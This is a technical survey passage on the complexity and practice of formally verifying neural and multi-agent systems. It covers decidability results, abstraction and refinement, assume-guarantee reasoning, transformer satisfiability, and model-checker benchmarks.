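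Trying every strategy still takes a long time in larger models, and the problem is NP-hard even when the formula being checked is fixed. Suppose an opponent chooses a clause, such as "*x* or not *y*", from a propositional formula. The agent must pick a variable from that clause and then give it a value that makes the clause true. If the agent sees only the variable when it chooses the value, it must give that variable the same value whichever clause was chosen. It then has a winning strategy exactly when some assignment makes all the clauses true, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem. The class Δ₂P in the table covers polynomial-time algorithms that can also call a solver for NP problems, which a checker needs to do for nested coalition operators.

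Other restrictions make the problem decidable without removing memory altogether:

- **Memory of limited length.** This again leaves finitely many strategies.
- **A coalition of one.** The checker can track the set of states that the agent considers possible. There are at most 2ⁿ such sets for *n* states, and Belardinelli and colleagues cite an exponential-time result for this case.
- **Hierarchical observation.** The agents can be ranked so that each observes everything the next one does. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that model checking ATL\* is then decidable. In the construction above, neither agent 1 nor agent 2 sees everything the other does.
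- **A time limit.** Within *k* steps an agent can have only finitely many histories. A corridor robot that senses only whether it has crossed has 2ᵏ plans for its first *k* moves, or 1,024 for ten moves.

### Neural agents over a bounded number of steps

The finite-model results do not directly apply to neural agents, whose observations and states are usually vectors of real numbers. The next table gives the main results for ReLU networks. "Bounded" means a formula's truth depends only on a fixed number of steps.

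| System | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU network | Some allowed input gives an output in a given set | NP-complete |
| One memoryless agent and an environment | Safety for *k* steps | coNP-complete |
| One memoryless agent and an environment | Bounded CTL | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME |
| Several neural-symbolic agents | Bounded ATL\* | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXPTIME |
| Several agents, with or without memory | Bounded LTL | Decidable |
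| One agent, with or without memory | Unbounded "eventually" | Undecidable |

The first row is the reachability problem for a network. It is in NP because a solution can list which units are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the network is a linear function, and an algorithm can solve the remaining linear constraints in polynomial time. One example is whether the output of the two-unit network from the corridor, f(*d*) = max(0, *d* − 2) − max(0, *d* − 5), can exceed 1. If the first unit is on and the second off, the output is *d* − 2 for distances from 2 to 5 metres, so any distance between 3 and 5 metres is a solution. Finding the right list is difficult because *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ lists.

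Reachability is NP-hard because ReLU units can encode a logical formula. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not *x*" is 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" is 1 − max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*). Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 don't represent truth values, so to rule them out the network also outputs *x* − max(0, 2*x* − 1) for each input *x*, which between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. Some input then makes every clause output 1 and every extra output 0 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

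*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) puts such a network in a loop with an environment that can respond to each action in several ways. Checking safety over *k* steps is in coNP because a counterexample is one initial state and one run, which an algorithm can check quickly. The problem is coNP-hard even for a single step, by the argument for one network.

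Bounded CTL is harder because its formulas can alternate between "some next state" and "every next state". This lets them express statements such as "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* that makes *F* true", where *F* is a formula over those variables. Each step of the system sets one variable, so the statement can be written as EX AX EX *true-formula*, where *true-formula* holds in the states where the chosen values satisfy *F*. Deciding such statements is PSPACE-complete, so checking bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard.

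*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, also 2020) extended the method to several agents and coalition formulas. Its agents are neural-symbolic, meaning that each perceives its surroundings through a neural network and chooses actions by programmed rules. A typical formula is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X⁵ *safe*, which means that coalition A can ensure the system is safe after five steps. The lower bound carries over from CTL, because a formula about the coalition of all agents and the environment can express "some next state".

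For the upper bound, Akintunde and colleagues translate the negated formula into one mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A violation exists if and only if the program has a solution. An algorithm can guess the whole-number variables and solve for the rest, but the program may be exponentially large. For example, ten agents with two choices each have about a billion possible sequences of joint actions over three steps. The exact complexity between the two bounds is still unknown. They note that the problem would be PSPACE-complete if the search for violations never needed initial states with very long numerical descriptions.

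This bounded logic also gives agents more freedom than uniform strategies do. A coalition may choose different actions in two global states even if its members cannot tell those states apart. If the corridor robots sense only whether they have crossed, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ X² (*a* ∧ *b*) is true in this logic, although no pair of memoryless uniform strategies gets both robots across.

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give agents memory by using recurrent networks, which pass a list of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. They prove that bounded LTL is decidable by rewriting operators such as "within *k* steps" as combinations of "next". Linear constraints then describe every state reachable after *t* steps, and the number of variables grows only in proportion to *t*.

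They state that if a checker can decide separately whether a system satisfies φ and whether it satisfies ψ, it can also decide "φ or ψ". This does not follow, because a system satisfies an LTL formula only if all its runs do, and some runs may satisfy φ while the others satisfy ψ. In the unrestricted corridor, "A is across after one step, or it is not" holds on every run, but neither half holds on every run. The theorem is still correct, because a checker can encode the negation of the whole formula, with an integer variable for each "or", and search for a run that satisfies this negation.

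### Neural agents without a time limit

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that checking LTL without a time limit is undecidable. In the proof, a single agent's recurrent network simulates a Turing machine, and the environment only returns the agent's last action as its next state. They cite an earlier theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a given output of such a network ever exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1.

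A construction that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag published in 1995, which Hosseini and colleagues also cite, shows how a few numbers can hold an endless tape. One number *q* stores the part of the tape on one side of the head, and a second number stores the rest. Write *q* in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1, and put the symbol nearest the head first. The symbols 0, 1, 1 become 1/4 + 3/16 + 3/64 = 31/64. The network can then handle the tape with simple arithmetic:

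- To read the first symbol, it computes max(0, 4*q* − 2) − max(0, 4*q* − 3). The result is 0 if *q* is between 1/4 and 1/2, and 1 if *q* is at least 3/4.
- To remove that symbol, it multiplies *q* by 4 and subtracts the first digit.
- To add a symbol in front, it divides *q* by 4 and adds a quarter of the new digit.

Moving the head removes a symbol from one number and adds it to the other. If one output changes from 0 to 1 when the machine halts, the formula F (*output* > 1/2) is true if and only if the machine halts.

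Verification remains undecidable when the agent has no memory, because the environment can store the two numbers. Akintunde and colleagues proved this in their paper on non-deterministic environments. Hosseini and colleagues object that the proof in the later journal version builds a step function from ReLU units, which is impossible because ReLU networks compute only continuous functions and a step function jumps. But the base-4 code doesn't need a jump, because *q* never falls between 1/2 and 3/4. The theorem therefore still holds if the proof uses this code instead of the step function.

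The construction also needs numbers of unlimited precision, which no computer has. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network whose hidden state has *D* numbers of *k* bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. If the environment is finite too, every LTL property becomes decidable. This helps little in practice, because even 32 numbers of 32 bits give 2¹⁰²⁴ states, about 10³⁰⁸.

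### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, which process text by attention. For each position in the text, a transformer scores the other positions and combines information from them according to the scores. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can decide if a given transformer, which reads a text and either accepts or rejects it, accepts at least one text. Many safety questions take this form, such as whether a transformer ever accepts a text in which a required value is missing.

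If texts can be any length, no algorithm can decide for every transformer with hard attention whether it accepts at least one text. Hard attention takes information only from the positions with the highest score. The proof uses tiles with rules about which may be neighbours. A text can list the tiles of a triangular pattern row by row. From each tile, attention can find the next tile in the same row and the matching tile in the row below, so a transformer with four layers can check the whole pattern. This transformer accepts some text exactly if a valid pattern exists, and no algorithm can decide that for every set of tiles. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same holds for softmax attention, which gives every position some weight and is the usual kind in practice.

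Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable for any transformer whose output an algorithm can compute. The problem is then NP-complete if running time is measured against the limit itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it is measured against the much smaller number of binary digits needed to write the limit. Real language models have such a limit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), gives 256,000 tokens, or word pieces, as an example. There are far too many texts of that length to check one by one.

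Fixed-precision arithmetic also makes the problem decidable, but its complexity depends on how attention works. Sälzer and colleagues place the problem in NEXPTIME for a class of fixed-precision transformers whose hard attention averages over all positions tied for the highest score. In the transformers studied by Bergsträßer and colleagues, attention instead selects the leftmost or rightmost tied position, and the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can solve it in less than doubly exponential time. It is this hard because a small transformer of this kind can count to 2^(2^N), so the shortest text it accepts may be that long. Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that every such transformer has an equivalent LTL formula, at most exponentially larger than the transformer.

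These results are about transformers that give a single verdict. A language-model agent also writes text and reads it back, much as a Turing machine does with its tape. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer that can write unlimited intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Hongjian Jiang et al., 2026), cited in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026), extends this to softmax attention. Checking whether such an agent ever takes a certain action is therefore undecidable in general if nothing limits how much it can write.

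### Settling particular cases

If a verification problem is undecidable, no algorithm can stop with the right answer for every system and formula, but it may still be possible to verify a particular system. For example, if a robot's network outputs "wait" for every input, we can prove in a few steps that the robot never enters the corridor.

A simple search can settle many cases in one direction by checking whether a system is safe for one step, then two, then three. Given enough time and memory, it will find a violation if one is possible, but it will never end if the system is safe forever. For "eventually" properties, the search can confirm that all runs reach the goal within some common number of steps, but it cannot establish that a run never reaches it. It can also refute Dima and Ţiplea's formula ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ G *ok* whenever the formula is false, because the coalition must then already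 fail within some finite number of steps.

A checker can instead prove that a system is safe forever by finding an invariant, as described earlier for safety proofs. It can refute "eventually" by finding a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without reaching the goal. Either search may fail, in which case the checker has to report "unknown". Hosseini and colleagues used invariants to prove that one recurrent network keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever in a piecewise-linear model of the cart. Each proof took less than 12 seconds. Belardinelli and colleagues also accept "unknown" for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall. Their method replaces the model with one where agents have full information and refines the replacement if the result is undefined, but it may never reach a verdict.

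Limiting a text generator's task can make exact checking possible. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) applies this to a specialised transformer that turns a part's description into a sequence of operations. The method unrolls the model's word-by-word choices for one input into a Markov chain, which is a transition system with a probability on each transition. The model checker PRISM then tests probabilistic CTL formulas on the chain. Repeating this for many inputs gives the share of inputs for which a property holds with at least a chosen probability.

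## Theorems on what a simplified model preserves

Even when a verification problem is decidable, the model may be too big to check. This is common when a system has many agents, takes camera images as input or contains a large neural network. Lossless reductions, which produce a smaller model that satisfies exactly the same formulas, usually leave a model that is still too large, as Jamroga and Kim explain in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). Modellers therefore check a simpler model that may not satisfy the same formulas, and they need to know which verdicts carry over to the original.

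### Two ways to model a neural robot

Suppose that A always goes and that B decides with a neural network, which reads a camera image at every step. Suppose also that until A is across, the network outputs "wait" for every image the camera can deliver. Then the robots never crash. We want to prove this without including the network in the model.

One way is to let B take any action. The model then consists of the two columns of the corridor table in which A goes. It is an over-approximation, which means it keeps every behaviour of the original and may add others. If AG ¬*crash* held in this model, it would hold for the real robots, whatever B's network computed. But in this model B may go at the first step, which leads to Crash, so the proof fails even though the real system is safe.

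The other way is to replace the network with the rule its designers intended, "B yields whenever A is there". AG ¬*crash* is then true, and a checker proves it at once. But in this model B has no camera and reads A's position directly from the state. The proof would be the same even if the real network misclassified A as a shadow in one image out of a thousand. The model is idealised because it leaves out behaviour that a real agent of this kind can show.

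| How the model treats B | AG ¬*crash* if B always yields | AG ¬*crash* if B misreads some images of A |
|---|---|---|
| Real network | True | False |
| Free choice | False | False |
| "Yields whenever A is there" | True | True |

The free-choice model gives the wrong answer in the first column, and the idealised model gives the wrong answer in the second. These are the two kinds of error that simplification can cause. An over-approximation, such as the free-choice model, makes some true properties unprovable, while an idealised model allows proofs of some properties that are false of the real system. The first kind of error is easier to notice because the checker returns a counterexample that the modeller can inspect. A proof about an idealised model looks the same whether or not the real agent matches the model.

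### Simulation

To rely on an over-approximation, we have to show that every run of the original has a counterpart in it. The standard tool is a simulation, which Jamroga and Kim define in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023). A simple model N simulates the original M, with respect to some set of atomic propositions, if we can pair states of M with states of N so that

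- every initial state of M has a partner among the initial states of N;
- partners agree on all propositions in the set;
- whenever *s* has partner *t* and M can move from *s* to *s*′, N can move from *t* to a partner of *s*′.

Every run of M starts in a state that has an initial partner in N, by the first condition. The third condition then supplies a partner for each later state in turn, so N has a run that matches the run of M step by step. By the second condition, both runs have the same labels. Whether an LTL formula holds on a run depends only on the labels, so a formula that holds on every run of N also holds on every run of M.

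The same argument, repeated for each nested quantifier, covers universal CTL\*, the part of CTL\* in which **A** is the only path quantifier and negation applies only to atomic propositions. Formulas with **E** don't carry over. If B is free to do anything, EF *crash* is true in the simplified model, even though the real robots cannot crash. To prove that something is possible, or to refute a universal formula, we need an under-approximation, in which every transition has a counterpart in the original, so any crash in the model can also happen in the original.

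In the corridor, a state of the real system includes B's current image. If we pair each such state with the table state that has the same robot positions, all three conditions hold. The pairing doesn't depend on how the network works, so we can justify the free-choice model without analysing the network.

### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

Many over-approximations come from merging states. The merged model can move from one group to another if some state in the first group can move to some state in the second. For example, under the simple control rule, A goes first and B goes once A is across, so the only run is Start, A-over, then Done forever. Suppose we merge Start and A-over into one state, Waiting, and keep only the propositions *b* and *crash*, which are false in both Start and A-over.

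Waiting can lead to Done, because A-over does, and back to itself, because Start leads to A-over. G ¬*crash* is true in the merged model and so in the original. F *b* is false there, because a run may stay in Waiting forever. No run of the original does this, so the counterexample is spurious. Merging often produces spurious counterexamples to liveness properties in this way, because when a run passes through two states in sequence, merging them turns the step between them into a loop.

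A checker tests whether a counterexample is spurious by replaying it in the original model. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real. If it gets stuck, the checker splits the group of states where that happened and checks the property again. This is called refinement. Here the replay reaches A-over and cannot stay there. Splitting Waiting into Start and A-over removes the loop, and F *b* becomes provable. With a finite model, refinement ends at the latest when every group contains a single state, but by then the simplified model is as large as the original.

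For the neural robot, refinement requires analyzing the network itself. In the counterexample, B goes at the first step, so to replay it the checker must determine whether the network outputs "go" for at least one image of A waiting at the far end. This is the NP-complete reachability problem from the previous section, which verifiers handle by methods such as computing bounds on the network's outputs. They also need a mathematical description of the images that can occur, covering every lighting condition and viewing angle, and usually none exists.

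### Coalitions and three-valued verdicts

A formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true when the coalition C has a strategy under which ψ holds on every run. Extra moves for C make the formula easier to satisfy, while extra moves for its opponents make it harder, so approximating everyone's moves in the same direction is not enough. To prove the formula safely, a checker should give C fewer choices than it really has and let the rest of the system do more than it really can. To refute the formula, it should do the reverse.

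Belardinelli and colleagues build both approximations from the same groups of states. For a given joint action, a may-transition connects two groups if some state in the first leads to some state in the second. A must-transition connects them if every state in the first leads to some state in the second. The formula is true if C has a strategy, made of actions that occur in must-transitions, for which ψ is true on every run of may-transitions that can result. It is false if, for every strategy C might have, ψ is false on some run of must-transitions. Otherwise it is undefined. An atomic proposition is also undefined in a group if it is true in some of the group's states and false in others.

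Merge Start and A-over again, this time in the unrestricted corridor.

| Joint action in Waiting | May lead to | Must lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | Waiting | Waiting |
| A goes, B waits | Waiting | Waiting |
| A waits, B goes | B-over or Done | Nothing |
| Both go | Crash or Done | Nothing |

⟨⟨B⟩⟩ G ¬*crash* is true, because B can wait forever. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F *b* is false, because B may wait forever whatever A does. ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ F *b* is undefined. B would have to go at some point, and no must-transition covers that action, so the checker can prove neither that going works nor that it fails. The two merged states differ here, because B can cross from A-over without A's help, but at Start A may go at the same moment. If the checker had used only may-transitions, it would have reported "false", which is wrong for A-over.

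Belardinelli and colleagues prove that both definite verdicts, true and false, carry over to the original model if every coalition operator in the formula names the same coalition. They use this result to work around the undecidability of ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall. They put two states in the same group if any member of the coalition cannot tell them apart, so if one member confuses state 1 with state 2 and another confuses state 2 with state 3, all three belong to one group. A strategy that chooses one action per group is then uniform, and the merged model can be checked as if every agent had full information.

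Such groups can be too coarse. In one example, two trains and a controller each choose left or right. Train 1 cannot see train 2's choice, and the controller cannot always tell which train agreed with it. Linking the outcomes that either of them confuses puts four outcomes in one group, and "train 1 and the controller agreed on left" is true in two of them and false in the other two. The refinement procedure splits the group into these two pairs. The split is safe because train 1 and the controller both chose left to reach the first pair and right to reach the second, so any strategy they follow leads to only one pair.

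*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) extended the three verdicts to Strategy Logic. Their tool writes two ordinary models, one for proving a formula and one for refuting it, and passes them to an existing checker, MCMAS. They tested it on a scheduler that grants processor time to competing processes, checking that no two processes ever hold the processor at the same time. Without merging, MCMAS took about an hour for three processes and exceeded the three-hour limit for four. With merging, it verified nine processes in half a minute. The model shrank from 2,817 states and 5.9 million transitions to 12 states and at most 123 transitions.

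An expert had chosen which states to merge, and the choice suited this requirement. To test the same merged model on other requirements, the researchers generated 10,000 random formulas, and 83 per cent received a definite verdict. Random formulas may be easier or harder than those an engineer would write, so the figure is only a rough guide. The tool also requires each agent to follow a single strategy throughout a formula. This excludes the Nash equilibrium formula given earlier, which compares an agent's strategy with an alternative.

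### Removing variables

The scheduler tool has to build the full model before it can merge any states. This took 18 minutes for nine processes, and for ten the full model did not fit in memory. Jamroga and Kim avoid the problem by simplifying the description of each agent instead. In their format, an agent is a small diagram of locations connected by actions, with variables that the actions read and change. The user selects variables to remove, and the program estimates which values each one can have at each location. It then replaces every action that reads a selected variable with one copy per possible value, and deletes the instructions that assign it a new value.

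In their introductory example, a voter chooses one of three candidates and afterwards either shows a coercer proof of the vote or refuses. Removing the variable that records the choice makes the model smaller, but it also splits the action "show proof" into three, one per candidate. The simplified voter can then show proof of any vote, including one she didn't cast, which the original voter can't do.

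If the estimates include every value that a variable can reach, the simplified model is an over-approximation. Jamroga and Kim prove that a universal CTL\* formula that is true in the over-approximation is also true in the original model, provided that the formula doesn't mention a removed variable. If the estimates include only values that the variable certainly reaches, the simplified model is an under-approximation, and a universal formula that is false in it is also false in the original.

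They measured the gains on a model of a postal election. The formula required that the authority never sends more ballot packages than there are voters, and never counts more votes than the number of packages it has sent. The simplified version drops the voters' memory of how they voted and whether they signed the declaration. At some stages, it also drops the record of how each package was delivered. The figures are for three candidates.

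| Voters | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 236,000 states, 1 second | 5,940 states, under 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 5.2 million states, 25 seconds | 42,100 states, 0.4 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 297,000 states, 5 seconds |
| 8 | Out of memory | 14.4 million states, 349 seconds |
| 9 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

The simplification therefore raised the limit from five voters to eight. Every check that finished gave a definite answer, but the number of states still grows about sevenfold with each voter. For a second formula, which was false, under-approximation also cut the number of states sharply but saved no time, because the checker, UPPAAL, explores a model while generating it and stops at the first violation. It found one almost immediately in the original model.

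Their tool paper adds a network of AI agents that learn from data and pass what they have learned to their neighbours, while an attacker impersonates one of them. Removing all the learning agents' variables except the quality of their knowledge cut the number of states by 77 per cent for two agents and by 99 per cent for five, and raised the limit on agents from five to seven. Even the original model contains no neural network and represents what an agent has learned by a quality level, so the figures show how far over-approximation can shrink a model that was already idealised.

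*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, 2025) extends variable removal to models with real-valued clocks. Such models could represent the robot that needs three seconds to cross the corridor.

### Checking agents separately

Another way to avoid the full model is to check one agent at a time. Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces everything around the agent with an assumption, which is a smaller model of what the surroundings may do. The proof then shows that the agent achieves its goal in any surroundings that satisfy the assumption, and that the real surroundings satisfy it.

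*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) applies this to coalitions. In its rule, each member has a goal and an assumption about the agents it interacts with. If every member has a strategy that achieves its goal under its assumption, and those agents satisfy the assumption, then the coalition can achieve all the goals together. As with simulation, the rule works because a strategy that succeeds against a set of possible behaviours of the surroundings still succeeds when some of those behaviours are removed.

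They tested the rule on voters who face a coercer, checking whether voter 1 can make sure she is never punished unless she votes for candidate 1. As the assumption, they used a simplified coercer who waits for voter 1's report and may treat the other voters in any way. With five voters, the full model had 6.4 million states, and the check did not finish within two hours. The assume-guarantee version had 55,200 states, and the faster of two algorithms found a strategy in under a tenth of a second. With seven voters, the checks timed out on both versions.

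Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski (2025) recall in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* that the rule is sound but not complete. The corridor example suggests why. A and B can get across together, so the coalition can achieve F *a* and F *b*. To prove A's part alone, we need an assumption about B that covers everything B is able to do, not only the strategy B will adopt. B is able to go at the first step, so A cannot guarantee its own crossing. A second rule solves this by letting the user check several members as one group. This rule is complete, but in the worst case the group is the whole coalition and little is gained.

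Probabilities complicate the combination further, because if A and B each succeed with probability 0.9, the probability that both succeed may be as low as 0.8. Jamroga and colleagues propose several rules for probabilistic systems and prove them sound for coalitions that don't randomise their own moves.

Requirements may also conflict, so agents can satisfy them only to a degree. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) gives the example of two delivery vehicles and a camera vehicle serving a building site. After each call, the camera and at least one delivery should arrive within two steps, but a delivery vehicle scores only half on its own requirement if it ever travels in bad weather. A contract fixes which combinations of individual scores are acceptable and what each vehicle may expect of the others,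 such as which one drives in bad weather. Engineers can then design and check each vehicle against the contract separately. The method is sound and complete, but every agent must be able to observe all the others' outputs.

### Leaving out a perception network

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a compromise between the two models of robot B. Suppose the network estimates A's distance from the mouth of the corridor, and B goes only if the estimate is above 3 metres. We can leave the network out and still prove that the robots are safe if we assume that the estimate never exceeds 3 metres when A is at the mouth. The true distance there is zero, so the network can be wrong by 2 metres without causing a crash.

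Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) derive such conditions automatically in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, using the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network estimates from a camera picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it points, and a simple controller turns left, turns right or goes straight. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

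The checker found no errors when the estimates were perfect, but the aircraft could break both rules when the estimates could take any value at any time. Păsăreanu and colleagues then computed the weakest assumption, which allows exactly those sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe. The algorithm starts from the states in which the aircraft has broken a rule and works backwards to the estimates that lead there. A network keeps the aircraft safe in this model if and only if it satisfies the assumption.

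The assumption allows many errors. If the aircraft is right of the centre and points right, the network may estimate that the aircraft is in the centre or that it points straight ahead, but not both. The controller still turns left if the network makes only one of these mistakes. The assumptions are also small. For a version that refers only to the network's estimates, the algorithm reduced a model of 92,709 states to an assumption of 301 states in 82 seconds.

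However, the proof lacks its second half, which would show that the camera and network satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove and propose monitoring the estimates during operation instead. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it has to reject some sequences of estimates that would have been harmless. Using error rates from 11,108 images, they calculated that the probability of violating the monitored assumption approached 1 for both networks they tried as the aircraft taxied for longer.

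Other researchers replace the network with a tighter approximation than free choice, and they meet the same obstacle. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) points out that the difficulty moves from verifying the network to proving that the replacement over-approximates it, and offers statistical evidence of the replacement's precision. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) uses the network's performance on recorded data to build a small probabilistic model of it for each environmental condition.

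Simulation then holds only with a certain confidence, and only for conditions like those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) accounts for both limits. It gives each error probability as a range wide enough that the model contains the real system's behaviour with a chosen confidence. When the system moves to a new environment, the method estimates how likely the ranges are to still hold and weakens the safety guarantee accordingly.

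## Tests of model checkers on hand-written agents

Every agent in the tests below is a small hand-written program, so there is no neural network to leave out or approximate. The tests show which logics are usable in practice, and on how large a system, which gives a baseline for the extra computation that neural components need. They cannot show whether the hand-written agents behave like deployed ones, because the researchers compare tools with each other, not models with real systems.

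### Storing sets of states as diagrams

An explicit checker stores every state separately, while a symbolic checker describes states with true-or-false variables and stores a whole set of states as one formula. For twenty corridor robots, we need one variable per robot ("is it across?") and one for the crash. The formula ¬*crash* stands for all 1,048,576 states without a crash.

Checkers usually store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which *Symbolic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Turn-based Stochastic Games* (2022) explains. Each node of the diagram tests one variable and has a branch for true and a branch for false. Following the branches for a state leads to 1 if the state is in the set and to 0 if it isn't. The program merges identical parts of the diagram and drops tests that make no difference. For example, if we ignore crashes, an even number of the twenty robots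 are across in 524,288 states. The diagram for this set has only 39 test nodes, because all that matters at each test is whether the count so far is even or odd. The size can depend heavily on the order of the tests, and some sets have no small diagram in any order.

The checker stores the transitions as another diagram, with a second copy of the variables for the next state. It can then process all states at once. To check ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ G ¬*a* ("B alone can keep A from crossing") in the two-robot corridor, it proceeds as follows:

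1. It starts with all states where *a* is false, which are Start, B-over and Crash.
2. It removes every state where each of B's moves may lead out of the set. B-over goes, because A may cross from there whatever B does. Start stays for now, because if B goes, the next state is B-over or Crash.
3. It repeats the step with the smaller set. B-over is no longer in it, so both of B's moves at Start may lead out, and the checker removes Start.
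4. It repeats the step again. Only Crash is left and nothing changes, so it stops.

The state Start isn't in the final set, so the formula is false there. For "eventually", the checker adds states instead of removing them.

### From ATL\* to parity games

For ATL\*, the checker must also track how far a run has met each of the formula's temporal conditions. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli do this with parity games, in which two players move along a graph forever. Each position has a whole number called its priority, and the first player wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

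To check ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ, their tool ATL\*AS first translates the LTL formula ψ into a deterministic automaton whose states have priorities. For GF *p*, the priority can be 0 when *p* is true and 1 when it is false. The lowest recurring priority is then 0 exactly if *p* is true infinitely often. For FG *p*, the priority can be 2 when *p* is true and 1 when it is false, so the game is lost exactly if 1 occurs infinitely often.

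The tool then pairs the states of the system with those of the automaton and splits each step into two moves, in which the coalition C chooses its actions and then the other agents respond. C can win the resulting game from a state if and only if ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ψ is true there.

Finite runs need only an ordinary finite automaton, which accepts or rejects a run when the run ends. C has to avoid every position where the system has stopped and the automaton rejects. The checker can use the loop from the corridor example to find out whether C can do this.

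### Running times of ATL\*AS

In the first benchmark, agents change a shared counter, and the formula states that a coalition can bring the counter to its maximum before the run ends. The explicit version of ATL\*AS took more than 27 hours on a model with nearly 500,000 states. The symbolic version took less than an hour and a half on a model with over 3 million states.

The second benchmark keeps the model at about 1,000 states and lengthens the formula, which requires the counter to reach a series of values. Running time grew linearly with the number of values up to 11, and exponentially after that. Most of the time was spent translating the formula into an automaton. ATL\*AS runs three translation programs in parallel and uses whichever finishes first, but at 19 values all three ran out of resources. The parity-game method for infinite runs was slower than the symbolic finite-run method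 on both benchmarks, often by several orders of magnitude.

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also compared ATL\*AS on infinite runs with MCMAS-SL[1G], a checker for a fragment of Strategy Logic that includes ATL\*. They used a model of a scheduler that shares a resource among processes, and a formula requiring that no process waits forever. They describe ATL\*AS as the first implementation of full ATL\* on infinite runs, but *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023) had already introduced HyMASMC, which checks ATL\* formulas by solving parity games, and tested it on the same scheduler.

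| Processes | Reachable states | ATL\*AS | MCMAS-SL[1G] | HyMASMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 3 | 21 | 1.6 s | 4.0 s | 2.1 s |
| 4 | 49 | 3.2 s | 234 s | 24 s |
| 5 | 113 | 6.9 s | 4,339 s | 347 s |
| 6 | 257 | 21 s | 60,851 s | Not reported |

With six processes, ATL\*AS was about 2,800 times as fast as MCMAS-SL[1G], which needed almost 17 hours to check a model with 257 reachable states. The gap to HyMASMC is harder to interpret because its times come from a different computer and a different formula. The HyMASMC formula is true if the scheduler has one strategy that keeps every process from waiting forever. The formula printed for ATL\*AS is true if each process can guarantee that it won't wait forever itself, so the checker can solve a separate, simpler game for each process.

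The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a formula is to check. A simple formula was manageable with 3 million states, but a harder one was slow with a few hundred.

### A cyberattack scenario

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also modelled an attack on five servers. The attacker can scan a server, exploit a weakness to get in, and then gain administrator rights. Its goal is to steal data, corrupt files or disable a server, depending on the scenario. Two defenders can monitor a server, remove an intruder or restore the server from a clean copy. Each of these actions has a cost, and the defenders share a budget.

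The symbolic finite-run checker handled models with over a million states in less than an hour. It also found the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee ⟨⟨D₁, D₂⟩⟩ FG ¬*compromised*₁ in a ten-step attack aimed at stealing data. This budget depends on the rule that turns warning signs into a level of suspicion, which determines the actions a defender may take.

| Rule for suspicion | Smallest budget |
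|---|---|
| Proportional: weighted warning signs, rescaled | 10 |
| Aggressive: highest level at any critical sign | 12 |
| Conservative: weighted warning signs | 14 |
| Diversity: number of different signs | 14 |

These budgets guarantee less than they seem to. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli describe the property as "no server remains compromised", but the formula mentions only server 1. On a finite run, FG *p* is true whenever *p* is true in the last state. The defenders can therefore satisfy the formula even if the attacker gets into server 1 and copies its data, as long as they restore the server by the end of the run.

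The budgets may also be too low for real defenders, who might have to guess where the attacker is. Checking ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall is undecidable, so the model uses suspicion levels as a substitute for partial observation. These levels limit which actions a defender may take, but the choice among those actions can still depend on the full state, including the attacker's position.

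### MCMAS, EVE and PRISM-games

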